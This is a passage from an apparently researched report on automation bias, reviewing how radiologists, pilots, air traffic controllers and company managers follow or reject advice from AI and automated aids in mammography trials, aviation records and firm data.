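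In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues had nine experienced radiologists read mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. On average, the radiologists had made better recall decisions in the clinic and had differed less from one another there. Laboratory results may therefore understate how well people do at work and exaggerate the gap between strong and weak readers.

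Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, had ten expert readers from the New South Wales screening service each reread 200 of their own cases. Unlike in Gur's study, the readers' overall accuracy tended to be higher in the test than in the clinic, although the difference was significant for only a few of them. Soh and colleagues point out that Gur's radiologists had computer-aided detection in the clinic but not in the laboratory, which may explain why they did better in the clinic.

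Soh and colleagues' choice of cases could also have produced their result. A full set contained ten cancers that the reader had caught and ten that the reader had missed but a colleague had caught. The reader's clinical sensitivity on such a set is therefore 50%, probably well below their usual level. If the reader looks again and finds nine of the ten they caught earlier and four of the ten they missed, their sensitivity rises to 65% even though they are no more careful than before.

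On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, test decisions agreed with clinical ones at 0.72 or 0.73 when readers could see the women's earlier mammograms, and at 0.69 when they could not. Five other readers who took the same test twice under identical conditions agreed with themselves at 0.77. So test decisions match a group's clinical decisions almost as well as they match the results of a repeated test. The match is weaker for individual readers, since six of their 15 comparisons fell into the study's "moderate" band.

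Neither study shows whether people follow wrong advice as readily at work as in a test, because neither varied the advice. One reason to doubt that they do is that cancer is much rarer in screening. Two-thirds of the women in the eye-tracking experiment had cancer, compared with about 0.4% of a North American screening population, according to Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), and people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Without AI, readers in a clinic would therefore probably find fewer than 71% of the cancers that the AI misses, which leaves fewer that wrong advice could cause them to miss.

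### The software that came before

Experiments can also make an aid look better than it proves to be in practice. Before today's AI products, radiologists used computer-aided detection, the mammogram software that Alberdi and colleagues studied.

Taplin and colleagues tested the software's effect by having 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, with and without it, in sessions six months apart. Patient Care reported that the radiologists found 63.2% of the cancers that appeared within a year without the software and 62% with it. The effect was different for visible masses that the software had marked, so the small average difference hid variation between kinds of case, as in Alberdi and colleagues' study.

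American clinics still adopted the software widely, and insurers paid for it. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, writes that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. His article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, so it supports that finding but doesn't show how large the shortfall was.

Low prevalence may explain part of the disappointment. Suppose a program marks 90% of cancers and also marks something on half of all healthy women. In a test set of 50 women with cancer and 50 without, 45 marks are right and 25 are wrong, so readers have good reason to take them seriously. In a clinic where six women in every 1,000 have cancer, about five marks are right and 497 are wrong. These figures are invented, but false marks will far outnumber right ones in the clinic for any program that often marks healthy women. Radiologists who learn to dismiss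 the marks will dismiss most of the right ones too, and g, the chance that a right correction changes a wrong answer, falls towards zero.

### An alert that follows the radiologist's decision

Current AI software avoided many of these false marks in a German study known as PRAIM. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. For each woman, the study's 119 radiologists could choose between their usual software and an AI viewer made by the company Vara. At least one of the two radiologists who read a woman's mammograms used the AI viewer for 260,739 women.

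The AI gave two kinds of advice, and none on the cases in between. In the list of cases waiting to be read, it tagged mammograms "normal" if it scored them as very unlikely to show cancer. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read these without a mark on the image. If she called one unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious region highlighted, and she had to accept or reject it.

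The alert appeared for 2,233 women, and radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them (48%). The accepted cases went through the same process as any other suspicious mammogram. A consensus conference, which includes the two readers and a head radiologist, discussed them and recalled 541 women, so about half of the accepted alerts did not lead to a recall. Of the recalled women, 204 had cancer. The other 337 did not, a modest number among 260,739 women.

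These numbers do not yet show that the radiologists chose well. If they had accepted alerts at random, the 1,156 rejected alerts would contain roughly 219 cancers, about as many as the accepted ones did. The radiologists presumably did better than chance, but only later diagnoses can show by how much. Eisemann and colleagues plan to look for these diagnoses over two to three years, and a large number would mean underreliance.

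They also write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably true of many, but the second radiologist may have spotted some of them independently in double reading.

Eisemann's team credits having the radiologist read first for limiting automation bias, but reading first made little difference in an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that radiologists followed wrong AI advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw it before their own reading. When they saw it afterwards, they abandoned a correct first impression in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

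The German programme may protect women by limiting the mistakes that the alert can cause. The alert appears only when the radiologist has called the images unsuspicious, so it can lead her to send a healthy woman to the conference but not to dismiss a cancer she has already seen.

### A tag that comes before the reading

By contrast, the radiologist can see the "normal" tag in the list before she opens the images, and the viewer has a tab that shows only the tagged cases in sequence for faster reading. The eye-tracking experiment found that readers missed cancers in this situation.

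Radiologists read the tagged cases in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for cases without advice. But the tagged cases were mostly the easy ones, and the researchers could not time radiologists who used the usual software, so the difference does not show that the tag made radiologists hurry.

A better comparison is possible because the AI also classified the mammograms of women whose radiologists did not use its viewer.

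| Mammograms that the AI classified as normal | AI viewer used | AI viewer not used |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.23% | 1.08% |
| Biopsied | 82 (5.3 per 10,000) | 86 (8.0 per 10,000) |
| Cancers found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

If the radiologists with the AI viewer had found cancers at the same rate as the others, they would have found about 36 instead of 20. Automation bias would produce a shortfall like this, but the difference is on the edge of what chance could explain. The plausible range runs from almost no shortfall to one of about 70%.

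Other figures in the table count against that reading. If radiologists had become careless about tagged cases, they should have sent fewer of them to the conference, but they sent slightly more and recalled slightly more women. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag could reduce false recalls by "exploiting" automation bias, but the raw counts show no such reduction.

The raw counts are also not adjusted for differences between the groups. Some radiologists read the tagged cases in the AI viewer and then went back to their usual software for the rest, partly because the usual software had a better zoom and made conferences easier. A radiologist who noticed something odd on a tagged mammogram may have switched software to examine it. If so, the cancer could have ended up in the comparison group even though the tag hadn't misled anyone.

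Because of the same switching, the researchers changed their planned analysis to adjust for which radiologists had read each case and for the AI's classification. The adjusted detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and the recall rates were 37.4 and 38.3. The raw figures were 6.4 and 6.0 for cancers and 44.5 and 38.4 for recalls. Both sets of figures show more cancers found with AI, but only the adjusted figures show no increase in recalls. Vara paid for the study and took part in its design and writing, and three of its authors work for the company.

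### A randomised trial in Sweden

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The AI sorted mammograms for reading by one radiologist or two, and it also helped radiologists detect suspicious findings. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, and that their reading workload was 44% lower with the AI.

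Even when radiologists find more cancers with AI, they may still miss some because of it. The best available check is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. It does make an increase of more than about a fifth, the limit the researchers had set in advance, unlikely.

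Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In this trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, so it rises when radiologists find more cancers at screening, even if just as many surface later. If the AI group had had the control group's 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been about 78.5%, so most of the improvement comes from the extra detections.

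Some of those extra cancers would have surfaced in a later screening round, and finding them early may help. Others might never have caused illness. The same uncertainty applies to the German study, which found one extra cancer per 1,000 women. About 60% of its extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. In MASAI, by contrast, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

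### How readers can lose cancers while the programme finds more

The Swedish result does not refute the experiments. The formula for correct answers lost and gained shows why, if we apply it only to women with cancer and count the absence of a mark as wrong advice.

Suppose that 1,000 women have cancer and that radiologists working without AI find 73.8% of them, as in MASAI's control group. Let f be 0.45, from the eye-tracking experiment. No trial has measured g, so the table uses 0.42, chosen because it brings the result close to the Swedish figure if the AI misses one cancer in ten. This value is not unreasonable, given that the German radiologists accepted 48% of all alerts, whether right or wrong.

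| Share of cancers the AI misses | Lost | Gained | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35%, as in the eye-tracking test | 116 | 72 | 738 | 694 |
| 10% | 33 | 99 | 738 | 804 |

If relying on the AI made readers miss nearly half of the cancers it overlooks, the programme would do better in the second row and worse in the first. With these values, the gains and losses are equal when the AI misses about a quarter of cancers. The calculation is rough because MASAI also changed how many radiologists read each case, and because the cancers that the AI misses are probably harder than average for people too, which would make the loss smaller.

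The German counts allow a similar calculation with fewer assumptions. Deferring to a "normal" tag can make radiologists miss only the cancers they would have found without it. At the comparison group's rate, the AI group had about 36 such cancers. At worst, if radiologists had cleared every mammogram tagged "normal" without looking, they would have missed all of these, while the safety net led to the detection of as many as 204 cancers.

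The loss is small because the AI issues the tag only when it is confident. It had classified as normal 25 of the 1,202 cancers found in the comparison group, or 2%. Across both groups, about one in 5,800 tagged mammograms contained a detected cancer, so an average radiologist in the study would have encountered roughly one such case in 20 months, while the radiologists in the 2023 experiment encountered 12 in 40 images.

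The German researchers also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged cases, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read everything. Recalls would have been 15% lower. Blind trust in the tag would have done almost no harm on average, but it would have harmed the 20 women whose cancers radiologists found despite the tag.

### Behaviour on the cases the AI got wrong

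Neither programme reports what a hospital would need to estimate f, which is how often radiologists with AI find the cancers that the AI misses, compared with radiologists without it. MASAI's interval cancers include tumours that nobody could have seen, tumours that the AI marked but a radiologist dismissed, and any that a radiologist missed because the AI had not marked them.

The last group could be too small to notice in the total. If the second row of the table were right, radiologists in the AI group would have lost about 14 of some 420 cancers and gained about 42. A difference of 14 women is well within the trial's margin of error for interval cancers, and some of those cancers might not have surfaced until a later round.

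The MASAI researchers could use the trial's records to answer the question directly. They could run the AI on the control group's mammograms, which radiologists read without it, and identify every woman in either group who had cancer but whom the AI scored as low risk. They could then compare the share of these cancers that radiologists found at screening in each group. Because women were randomly assigned to the groups, the two sets of cancers should be equally hard to see, which the German comparison cannot guarantee. If the AI scored one cancer in ten as low risk, each group would have about 40 such cancers, enough to detect a fall in the share found from 71% to 39%, but not from 71% to 60%.

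In MASAI, a low score could mean that one radiologist read the images instead of two, so the comparison could mix cancers missed for lack of a second reader with cancers missed because the only reader trusted the AI. The researchers could partly separate the two by looking at low-scored cancers that two radiologists read in both groups, if there were any.

The trials also don't show whether experience protects radiologists from accepting wrong advice, which was the clearest pattern in the 2023 experiment. PRAIM admitted radiologists with any level of experience, but it reports its results by the women's age, breast density and screening round, not by the radiologist's experience. Breaking down the 2,233 alerts by experience would show which radiologists accept advice more often, and adding the later diagnoses would show which of them accept it when it is wrong.

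Radiologists' behaviour could also change with time. Eisemann and colleagues say their data come from a learning phase, when radiologists were still getting used to the software, and Vara updated the product ten times during the study. Clauser, a breast-imaging specialist at the Medical University of Vienna whom Hall quotes, warns that experienced radiologists who are used to a good system may not notice when an update makes it worse. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of images typical of its own patients. Such a test would detect a rise in the share of cancers that the AI misses, but checking whether radiologists had stopped finding those cancers themselves requires some readings made without the AI's advice.

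## Do aviation records match what pilots do in simulators?

Screening trials can show whether a programme finds more cancers, but they cannot easily show how a radiologist behaves in the rare cases that the AI gets wrong. Aviation researchers can partly avoid this problem. Professional pilots do much of their training in simulators that closely copy a cockpit, so experimenters can introduce errors while experts do something close to their ordinary job. Governments and airlines have also kept records for decades of what goes wrong on real flights.

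### A checklist that ticks itself

With a paper checklist, pilots read each step and look at the switch or gauge it refers to. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes two computerised versions that NASA installed in a research simulator. One required the crew to acknowledge every item by hand, while the other sensed the aircraft's state and showed items as complete without crew action. Twelve crews from a major airline tested both versions and a paper checklist on a routine trip of four short flights.

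Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, studied crews in a simulated emergency that involved an engine shutdown. According to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, the automated checklist wrongly advised the crew to shut down the engine that was not on fire. With that checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional one.

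A quarter of crews erred even with the traditional checklist, so the automated one can't have caused all the errors made with it. If it prevented no errors, it misled two-thirds of the crews that would otherwise have chosen correctly (f ≈ 0.67), more than three times the figure from the pooled medical studies. But this estimate may rest on very few crews. If the scenario used the same 12 crews, divided equally among three checklists, then three of four crews erred with the automated checklist and one of four with the traditional one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about half the time.

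The 1992 study also compared crews who worked from the checklist with crews who worked from memory. Mosier and colleagues concluded that working from memory and relying on a self-ticking checklist both discourage pilots from gathering information. A memorized routine can also replace checking, so part of the problem does not depend on computers.

Electronic checklists also prevent mistakes. Boorman (2001), writing from Boeing, lists errors that crews make with paper checklists, such as forgetting steps they postponed until later in the flight, or doing the wrong steps when several related failures call for conflicting actions. An electronic checklist adds the postponed steps to the approach or landing list and collects the correct steps in one place. Boeing is describing its own product, but a fair assessment of the automated checklist should count these prevented errors as well as the wrong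 shutdowns.

### A fire that existed only on the screen

In 1998 Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Mark Burdick published a study of professional pilots who flew "glass" cockpits, in which screens replace most of the dials. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before flying, they were reminded that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire besides the message on the alerting display. The display then showed a false fire message, and nearly all the pilots shut down an engine.

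Afterwards, the same pilots said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They therefore rejected the defence that acting on the message was the safer choice, even though ignoring a real fire is usually worse than losing a healthy engine.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow an aid without consulting evidence that contradicts it, from strong automation bias, in which they follow it despite knowing of that evidence. Researchers can't easily tell the two apart with a questionnaire, because many pilots in the 1998 study "remembered" cues that they expected to accompany the event but that had not been there. A pilot who believes he saw a second sign of fire will report that he checked. In either case, these pilots would have learned nothing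 new from a lesson on which indicators to consult.

### Accountability, experience and a second pilot

The researchers told some of the pilots they would be accountable for their performance, and this made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, report the same pattern among students and commercial pilots. The commercial pilots are probably the same people as in the 1998 study, so only the students add new evidence.

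Mosier and colleagues found the link between feeling responsible and checking when they analysed the pilots' answers afterwards, and it can run in either direction. Feeling responsible may make pilots check, or pilots who have just checked everything may report feeling more responsible. An airline can't count on producing the effect by telling pilots they are accountable, since the experimenters did roughly that and it failed.

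According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the 1998 study found that experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to make omission errors, the opposite of the effect of experience in the mammography experiments. One possible reason is that veterans have flown thousands of hours in which the automation missed nothing, and have learned to check the gauges less often. Expertise in mammography may protect radiologists because it makes them better at reading the image themselves. Reading a gauge takes little skill, so experienced pilots' greater skill helps them less, and their habit of trusting the automation may matter more.

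Adding a second crew member made no detectable difference to the bias among Skitka's students, and in a companion experiment the bias persisted in crews of professional pilots. When the automation failed, the professionals' performance depended mostly on how well they had flown an ordinary leg and how important the event was. The effect of importance is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that pilots paid more attention to events that could hurt them.

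### Three kinds of field record

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accident investigations | A detailed reconstruction of a few flights | Flights on which crews behaved the same way and landed safely |
| Voluntary incident reports | Accounts by pilots and controllers of things that went wrong | Errors that nobody noticed or reported, and uneventful flights |
| Flight and radar data | What each recorded aircraft did | What the crew saw, believed and intended |

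The first two kinds of record leave out uneventful flights, which makes them almost useless for estimating a rate. Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators study 50 accidents and find that in 30 of them the crew had trusted the automation without checking it. If crews also do this on 60% of safe flights, failing to check did not make an accident more likely. If they do it on only 20% of safe flights, failing to check made an accident six times as likely. The investigators would have the same 30 cases either way, so accident reports alone cannot show which is true.

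Voluntary reports have further gaps. MITRE, an American research organisation, describes NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, which encourages crews and air traffic controllers to report their own mistakes. But the number of reports also rises when an airline urges its pilots to write them. A pilot who shut down an engine because of a false alert, and wrongly remembers a second warning, would file a report that shows no sign of automation bias.

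Surveys can ask pilots how often something happens. In a survey of pilots at one US airline, reported by AeroSafety World (2010), Hemant Bhana asked what share of the time they behaved in certain ways. One was failing to notice that the automation had changed mode after a distraction, such as when a controller assigns a new runway late and the crew has to reprogram the flight computer. Pilots can count only the changes they eventually noticed, so their answers leave out the omission errors a researcher most wants to count.

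Flight and radar data do include safe flights, but they have the same weakness as hospital logs. A radar track shows that an aircraft turned, but not whether an alert made the pilot or controller turn it.

### What accident investigators concluded

In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific near California. The autopilot stayed on, working to keep the wings level as the aircraft slowed. When it could no longer do so, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered and landed in San Francisco. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments properly. It named his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. *Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, a review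 of such events, includes this one.

The flight resembles the simulator experiments on omission errors. The instruments showed the aircraft slowing and banking, but the captain did not act on them while the automation seemed to be working.

In a later report, the NTSB placed more of the responsibility on the automation and the airline. In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall short of the runway in San Francisco, and three passengers died. The pilot had unintentionally switched off the automatic control of airspeed, and the crew did not notice in time that the aircraft was too slow. The NTSB included both errors in the probable cause, along with the crew's mismanagement of the descent and their delay in abandoning the landing. The contributing factors it listed included the complexity of the automatic systems and inadequate descriptions of them in Boeing's documents and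 Asiana's training. It also found that the airline's policy emphasised full use of automation and did not encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights.

Whether an accident counts as overreliance depends partly on the terms investigators use. Dismukes's NASA article on distraction describes a Lockheed L-1011 that crashed in December 1972 after its crew, absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light, did not notice that someone had accidentally knocked off the autopilot. One researcher could code this as reliance on the autopilot and another as distraction. The same article describes a DC-9 that landed with its wheels up because the crew, who had not been misled by any aid, were busy with an unstable approach and did not realise that they had left the hydraulic pumps on the wrong setting. Accident files include no unaided comparison group, so they cannot show how often such lapses happen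 without automation.

Some accidents fit strong automation bias better. During the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Jovchevski and colleagues, relying on an earlier account by Cummings, write that the operators followed the system's classification of the aircraft as hostile even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. The crews had seconds to decide and believed they were under threat, so the case is weaker evidence about calmer work. Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that an error is not automation bias if the operator had no reasonable chance to check.

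These cases show that some skilled professionals make the same kinds of errors in real operations as crews make in the simulator, but they don't show whether 75% or 1% of crews would do so.

### What official reviews added

In 2013 a working group of specialists from government, airlines, manufacturers and research published *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It drew on accident and incident reports and on observations by trained staff who sit in the cockpit during ordinary flights. These observations cover some uneventful flights, which accident files leave out.

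The group found that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene. It also found that crews still get confused about which mode the automation is in and make errors programming the flight computer, and that some pilots have weak manual flying skills. But the group found that pilots regularly prevent trouble by dealing with equipment faults and unexpected events, and that the aviation system depends on their doing so. It concluded that overreliance happens but did not estimate how likely a pilot is to follow a particular piece of wrong advice, which the simulator studies did measure.

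The US Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016) that the FAA lacked a sufficient process for ensuring that airlines train pilots to monitor automation while keeping up their manual skills. The FAA was also not well placed to determine how often airline pilots fly by hand, so a basic figure on the use of automation was missing even in aviation, the best-documented industry in this comparison.

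### Pilots who do not follow collision warnings

Airliners carry a system called TCAS that tracks other aircraft by their radio signals. If a collision seems possible, it tells the pilot to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the systems coordinate their instructions so that one pilot is told to climb and the other to descend. Because the order is direct, pilots have only seconds to decide, and the consequences are severe, the simulator results suggest that nearly all pilots would obey.

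In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, a paper from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Kuchar and Drumm (2007) use radar data from the Boston area to report how pilots responded to the system's instructions. In 13% of cases, the pilot responded as promptly and firmly as the system's designers had assumed. In 63%, the aircraft moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently. In 24%, it moved in the opposite direction to the instruction.

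Kuchar and Drumm think that some pilots who did the opposite of what TCAS instructed had seen the other aircraft and decided that the instruction was unnecessary. Such a pilot may be right, because TCAS has no information about planned level-offs and often reacts to aircraft that are about to level off at a safe distance. But he may have seen the wrong aircraft, and the other crew may be following an instruction that assumes he will obey his. The tracks do not show how many of these overrides were mistakes, since nearly all such encounters end safely whatever the pilot does.

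In July 2002 a Russian Tupolev and a DHL cargo jet approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and seconds later they received an instruction to climb from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. They continued to descend while the cargo jet's crew followed a TCAS instruction to descend. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. German investigators listed the controller's late intervention and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS instruction as immediate causes. They also found that the rules on TCAS at the time were incomplete and partly contradictory.

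The Tupolev's crew received conflicting advice from a controller and a machine, and followed the controller. In the simulator, the only evidence against the false fire alert was that the gauges showed no sign of fire, and doing nothing felt dangerous. Hearing a controller or seeing another aircraft gives a pilot a more vivid reason to doubt the machine. This may explain why compliance differs so much between the two settings, though no experiment has tested the same pilots with both kinds of conflict.

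### Controllers who kept responding to false alarms

Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when software projects the paths of two aircraft and predicts that they will come too close. Some investigators have partly blamed collisions on the "cry wolf" effect, in which people respond late or not at all to true alarms because so many have been false, according to Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*. Laboratory work and alert fatigue in hospitals gave the researchers reason to expect the effect among controllers.

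In the conference paper *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long that took, and whether the aircraft lost separation, meaning they came closer together than the rules allow. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not respond to true alerts later or less often, and their aircraft did not lose separation more often. Later or less frequent responses would have been expected if the controllers had lost faith in the alerts.

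This is a good test because the alerts came during real work and the researchers separated true alerts from false ones, which most hospital audits do only for a small sample. But it compares only five facilities, so it could have missed a modest cry-wolf effect. The facilities also probably differed in traffic and staffing as well as in false alarms.

Wickens and colleagues also found that controllers often acted before the alert appeared. These controllers were watching the aircraft themselves and already knew about the conflict when the alert came. A high response rate among them therefore reflects agreement rather than influence, as when a radiologist reads a scan before the AI's result arrives. Controllers who keep up their own watch have little reason to depend on the alerts or resent them. The study does not show how controllers behave when a conflict develops without an alert, because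 every case it examined included one.

The result may not extend to much worse systems. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes an air traffic system in West Africa that generated 315 conflict alerts in 11 months. Expert reviewers classed 313 as false. Two true alerts are too few to measure how well controllers there respond to real conflicts, but a controller who ignored every alert would have been right more than 99% of the time.

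The false alarms may have caused harm even without a cry-wolf effect. In *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) analysed operational data on several kinds of alert for the FAA and recommended changing both the algorithms and the way alerts appear on the screen.

### What a cockpit has that an office or clinic may lack

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the bias to users, technical design and organisations. Airlines have worked on all three for decades, unlike most employers who install an AI product.

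Pilots regularly practise handling failures in the simulator. The instructor is in effect planting errors, and a pilot who falls for one learns about it the same day. A clinic that installs an AI product may teach its staff how to operate it without ever showing them a wrong answer. Even so, the simulator studies suggest that instruction alone may not help much. The bias persisted among professionals despite explicit training to verify the automation, although the lesson about errors did help students.

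The second pilot offers less protection than it may seem, because both pilots look at the same displays and hear the same alert, which can mislead both at once. Two radiologists who read a mammogram separately are more independent, provided the second does not see the AI's mark first. Many office workers have no second reader.

The difference in reporting is larger. American operators must notify the NTSB of accidents and certain serious incidents, and crews can report lesser errors without punishment. No rule required anyone to check whether the lead-test reminder at Brigham and Women's Hospital had failed. When office staff accept a wrong AI recommendation, there will usually be no record of the mistake.

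An alert that is seldom wrong gives pilots few chances to follow bad advice, but they may also see its mistakes too rarely to learn to expect them. Clinic staff using an AI product that is wrong in one case out of ten will see it fail within days, so they might become warier than the pilots, at least about the kinds of mistake they can see.

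## Do managers and employees follow algorithmic recommendations in companies?

Companies can often measure the effect of rejecting an algorithm's advice. If a manager rejects a recommended price or hires against a test, the revenue or the new employee's length of service appears in ordinary records within months. Airlines and hospitals can rarely measure the effect of ignoring a warning, because most ignored warnings come to nothing. Studies of company records mostly find people rejecting advice that would have helped.

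### Hiring against a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms filling the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Turnover was a constant problem, since the median worker stayed only 99 days and spent the first weeks in paid training. The firms bought an online test that rated applicants green (high potential), yellow or red. They encouraged hiring managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

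The firms introduced the test at different sites on different dates. People hired after a site adopted it stayed about 25% longer than the researchers would have expected without it, so the test contained useful information. The researchers then looked at how often 445 managers made an "exception" by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired.

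The exception rate is the number of better-scored applicants passed over for each hire, summed across hires and divided by the largest total possible. Suppose a manager hires two people from five green, three yellow and two red applicants. If she hires one green and one yellow, she passes over four greens for the yellow, for a total of four. If she hired both reds, she would pass over the other eight applicants for each hire, for the largest possible total of 16. Her exception rate for hiring one green and one yellow is therefore 4/16, or 25%.

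The average exception rate was 22%. A manager who picked at random from an average pool, in which firms hired 19% of applicants, would have a rate of about 32%, while one who followed the test strictly would have a rate of zero. The average manager was therefore closer to ignoring the test than to following it. However, some of the exceptions are false because the records do not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down looks as if she overruled the test.

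Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher went with stays about 6% to 7% shorter, or roughly six days for a typical worker. This was true among managers at the same site with similar pools of applicants. But nobody assigned managers to make exceptions, so Hoffman and colleagues tested several innocent explanations:

- Green applicants may have declined offers. The result held when the researchers kept only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs.
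- Managers may have accepted shorter stays in return for better workers. Among 62,427 workers whose hourly output was on record, those hired by managers who made many exceptions were no more productive.
- Managers may have seen something in an interview that the test missed. The researchers therefore compared exceptions with better-scored applicants whom the same managers passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired before them, a difference that could be chance. Compared with reds hired as exceptions, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer.

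The last comparison is the most direct, though it covers only passed-over applicants who were still available and were eventually hired. It gives strong reason to doubt the managers who hired reds, but only weak reason to doubt those who hired yellows. The managers also had little chance to learn from their choices, because they generally did not supervise the people they hired.

### Markdown prices at Zara

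The managers who set clearance prices at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, had better feedback and a financial reason to act on it, because the company paid them in proportion to the revenue they generated. One manager per country decides each week how far to cut the price of each category of unsold clothes. In 2008 Zara tried software that forecasts demand and calculates the prices that should bring in the most revenue. *Clearance pricing optimization for a fast-fashion retailer* (Caro and Gallien, 2012) reports that the software raised clearance revenue by about 6% in a controlled test in Zara's Belgian and Irish stores.

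Zara expected managers to follow a pricing tool that had been shown to work and would raise their pay. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) report in *Believing in Analytics* that, during the winter sales of 2010, managers set the recommended price in 61.0% of cases in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in franchise countries. When managers departed from the recommendation, they usually set a lower price. The software's median recommended cut in a given week was zero, while managers' median cut was about 20%.

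Before they had the software, managers cut prices whenever stock looked likely to outlast the sales, and they merged price categories so they had fewer decisions to make. Many apparently continued to do so. For each extra week that a category would take to sell out, managers were about 0.9 percentage points more likely to override the software's recommendation. Unsold clothes are hard to ignore, but a company can earn more by leaving some unsold and selling the rest at a higher price.

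The Zara data also provide a rare field test of the laboratory prediction that a heavier workload raises reliance. In the countries with company-owned stores, each additional price category in a product group made an override 2.6 points more likely, contrary to the prediction. In the franchise countries, it made an override 1.5 points less likely, as predicted, but the statistical evidence is weaker. Managers with too much to do may hand the work to the software or fall back on an old habit that also saves effort. Laboratory experiments seldom allow the second response because their participants have no old habit.

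Zara tried to get managers to follow the software more often by changing the screen. In 2011 it began showing them the revenue measure the software was maximising, which made no clear difference. In 2012 it added the manager's own figure from the same week a year earlier, and franchise managers' adherence rose by about 9.5 points relative to other managers. The increase was 15.3 points among the franchise managers who had followed the software least, while adherence fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed it most. Some of that pattern is probably due to extreme scores tending to move towards the average. Zara also changed the screen for everyone at once, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one.

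Revenue improved as adherence rose, but the researchers did not estimate how much the overrides had cost. If the result from Belgium and Ireland holds elsewhere, Zara would have given up roughly 6% had every manager ignored the software. The cost of ignoring about half of the recommendations depends on which ones managers ignored.

### When following the advice means more work

Price managers only have to type a number to follow a recommendation, but workers in other jobs may refuse advice because they have to carry it out themselves. For *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi ran an experiment with a company that operates drinks vending machines around Tokyo. His algorithm chose which products each machine should stock and adjusted its choices every week based on sales. The workers had incentives to raise sales but were reluctant to follow the advice. HKUST (2022), the university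 where Kawaguchi worked on the study, reports that they gave the extra work as the main reason.

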